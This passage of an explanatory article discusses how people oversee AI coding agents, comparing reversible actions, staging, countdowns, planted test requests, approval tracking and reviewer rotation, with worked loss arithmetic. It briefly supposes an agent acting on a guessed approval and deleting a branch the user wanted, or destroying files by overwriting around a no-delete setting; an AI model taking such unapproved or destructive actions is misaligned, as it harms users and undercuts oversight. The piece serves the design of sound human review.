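Mistakes matter little here because a website doesn't get permission if the user ignores the icon, and the user can still grant it later. An agent that expects a refusal could likewise leave `login-redesign` on the server and list the deletion among the jobs the user can approve at the end. Acting on a predicted yes is much riskier, because if the prediction is wrong, the agent deletes a branch the user wanted to keep.

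### Making the action reversible

A developer can change the action so that a wrong answer does little damage, instead of guessing the answer. A server can keep deleted branches for 30 days. Software can stage an agent's changes, which means holding them in a separate area until the user accepts them. Or the agent can wait before it acts, to give the user time to cancel.

Suppose again that one branch deletion in 100 destroys 600 minutes of work. Without any protection, the average loss is 6 minutes per deletion. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful ones reduces this to 1.2 minutes, but has to read every request. If the server keeps deleted branches, restoring one takes 10 minutes and users notice nine in ten mistakes in time, the average loss is

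0.01 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 600) = 0.69 minutes

and nobody has to answer anything. A reviewer would need to catch more than 88% of harmful deletions to do better. Most of the remaining loss comes from mistakes that nobody notices in time, so keeping branches for longer would help more than making them quicker to restore.

Staging has the best test results of the three. The staging filesystem described earlier more than halved how often Claude Code needed the user. But the user still has to approve the changes at some point, and accepting 60 changed files without looking only postpones the problem. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless recommend reviewing related changes together, since an action is easier to judge in context.

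Yan proposes a short countdown before reversible actions, with a button to cancel and the option to undo the action afterward, but didn't test it. For irreversible actions, a countdown is a poor substitute for requiring approval. If the user is away when it runs out, the action goes ahead without review, just as it would after a careless yes.

Claude Cowork offers a simpler safeguard, a folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. The agent can still destroy a file by overwriting it, unless something keeps the earlier version. None of these methods can take back a payment or a message that has already gone out, but staging can keep a message in the drafts folder until the user sends it.

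### Keeping reviewers attentive

Some requests will remain, and somebody has to read them properly. Mitchell and colleagues have compiled a long list of ways to help, drawing on research into automation, human-computer interaction and cognitive science. It is a list of proposals, however, and few of them have results from people who supervise agents:

| Method | Evidence from people supervising agents |
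|---|---|
| Spelling out what a request would do | Volunteers refused more harmful requests, and slightly more harmless ones |
| Showing whether an action can be undone | Proposed by Salerno and colleagues, not tested |
| Planted test requests | Used by Anthropic to measure attention, not to improve it |
| Tracking approvals and reading times | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, not tested |
| Rotation and enforced breaks | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, not tested |

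Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether the user can reverse the action and how. This information is often available. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic's automated reviewer already receives a report on which changes git hasn't stored. A programmer could use the same report, but it must be right, because someone who reads "can be restored from backup" will relax. The makers of the Swedish competition show mistakenly thought they had a backup.

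Planted requests are the most promising item on the list, because they would show directly whether people are still reading the requests. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. An agent's software would occasionally display a harmful command that it would never run, and tell the user afterward if they approved it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or new training.

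The method needs many requests to measure one person's catch rate accurately. A programmer who answers 100 requests a day, one in 50 of them planted, sees 20 planted requests in two working weeks. If they refuse 16, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A company would learn more by combining the results of a whole team. Planted requests would also raise the share of requests that are harmful, in this example from 1% to about 3%, which might keep people looking. But 3% is still rare, and users may learn to recognize the tests without getting better at spotting real mistakes.

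Tracking takes less work, since the software only has to record what people already do. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for reviewers who approve requests faster and faster, who spend no more time on complicated requests than on simple ones, or who stop asking for details when the stakes rise.

A long run of approvals is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. A fairly careful person who refuses 2.8% of requests, like the one in the first example, still has a 24% chance of approving 50 in a row. Reading times are more revealing, because nobody can study a long, unfamiliar command in half a second. But tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employee who knows that the company measures reading time can wait before clicking.

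Breaks and rotation don't depend on people noticing that their attention has slipped. The students in the phone experiment refused more risky apps after a day off. But rest does little for someone who has learned to expect harmless requests.

Rotating reviewers has a drawback when the request depends on what the user meant. A fresh colleague can see that a command deletes a branch from the shared server, but only the programmer who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether that was the intention. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's work, so that they aren't tempted to approve it too easily. With coding agents, that would usually exclude the person who knows what the agent was meant to do.
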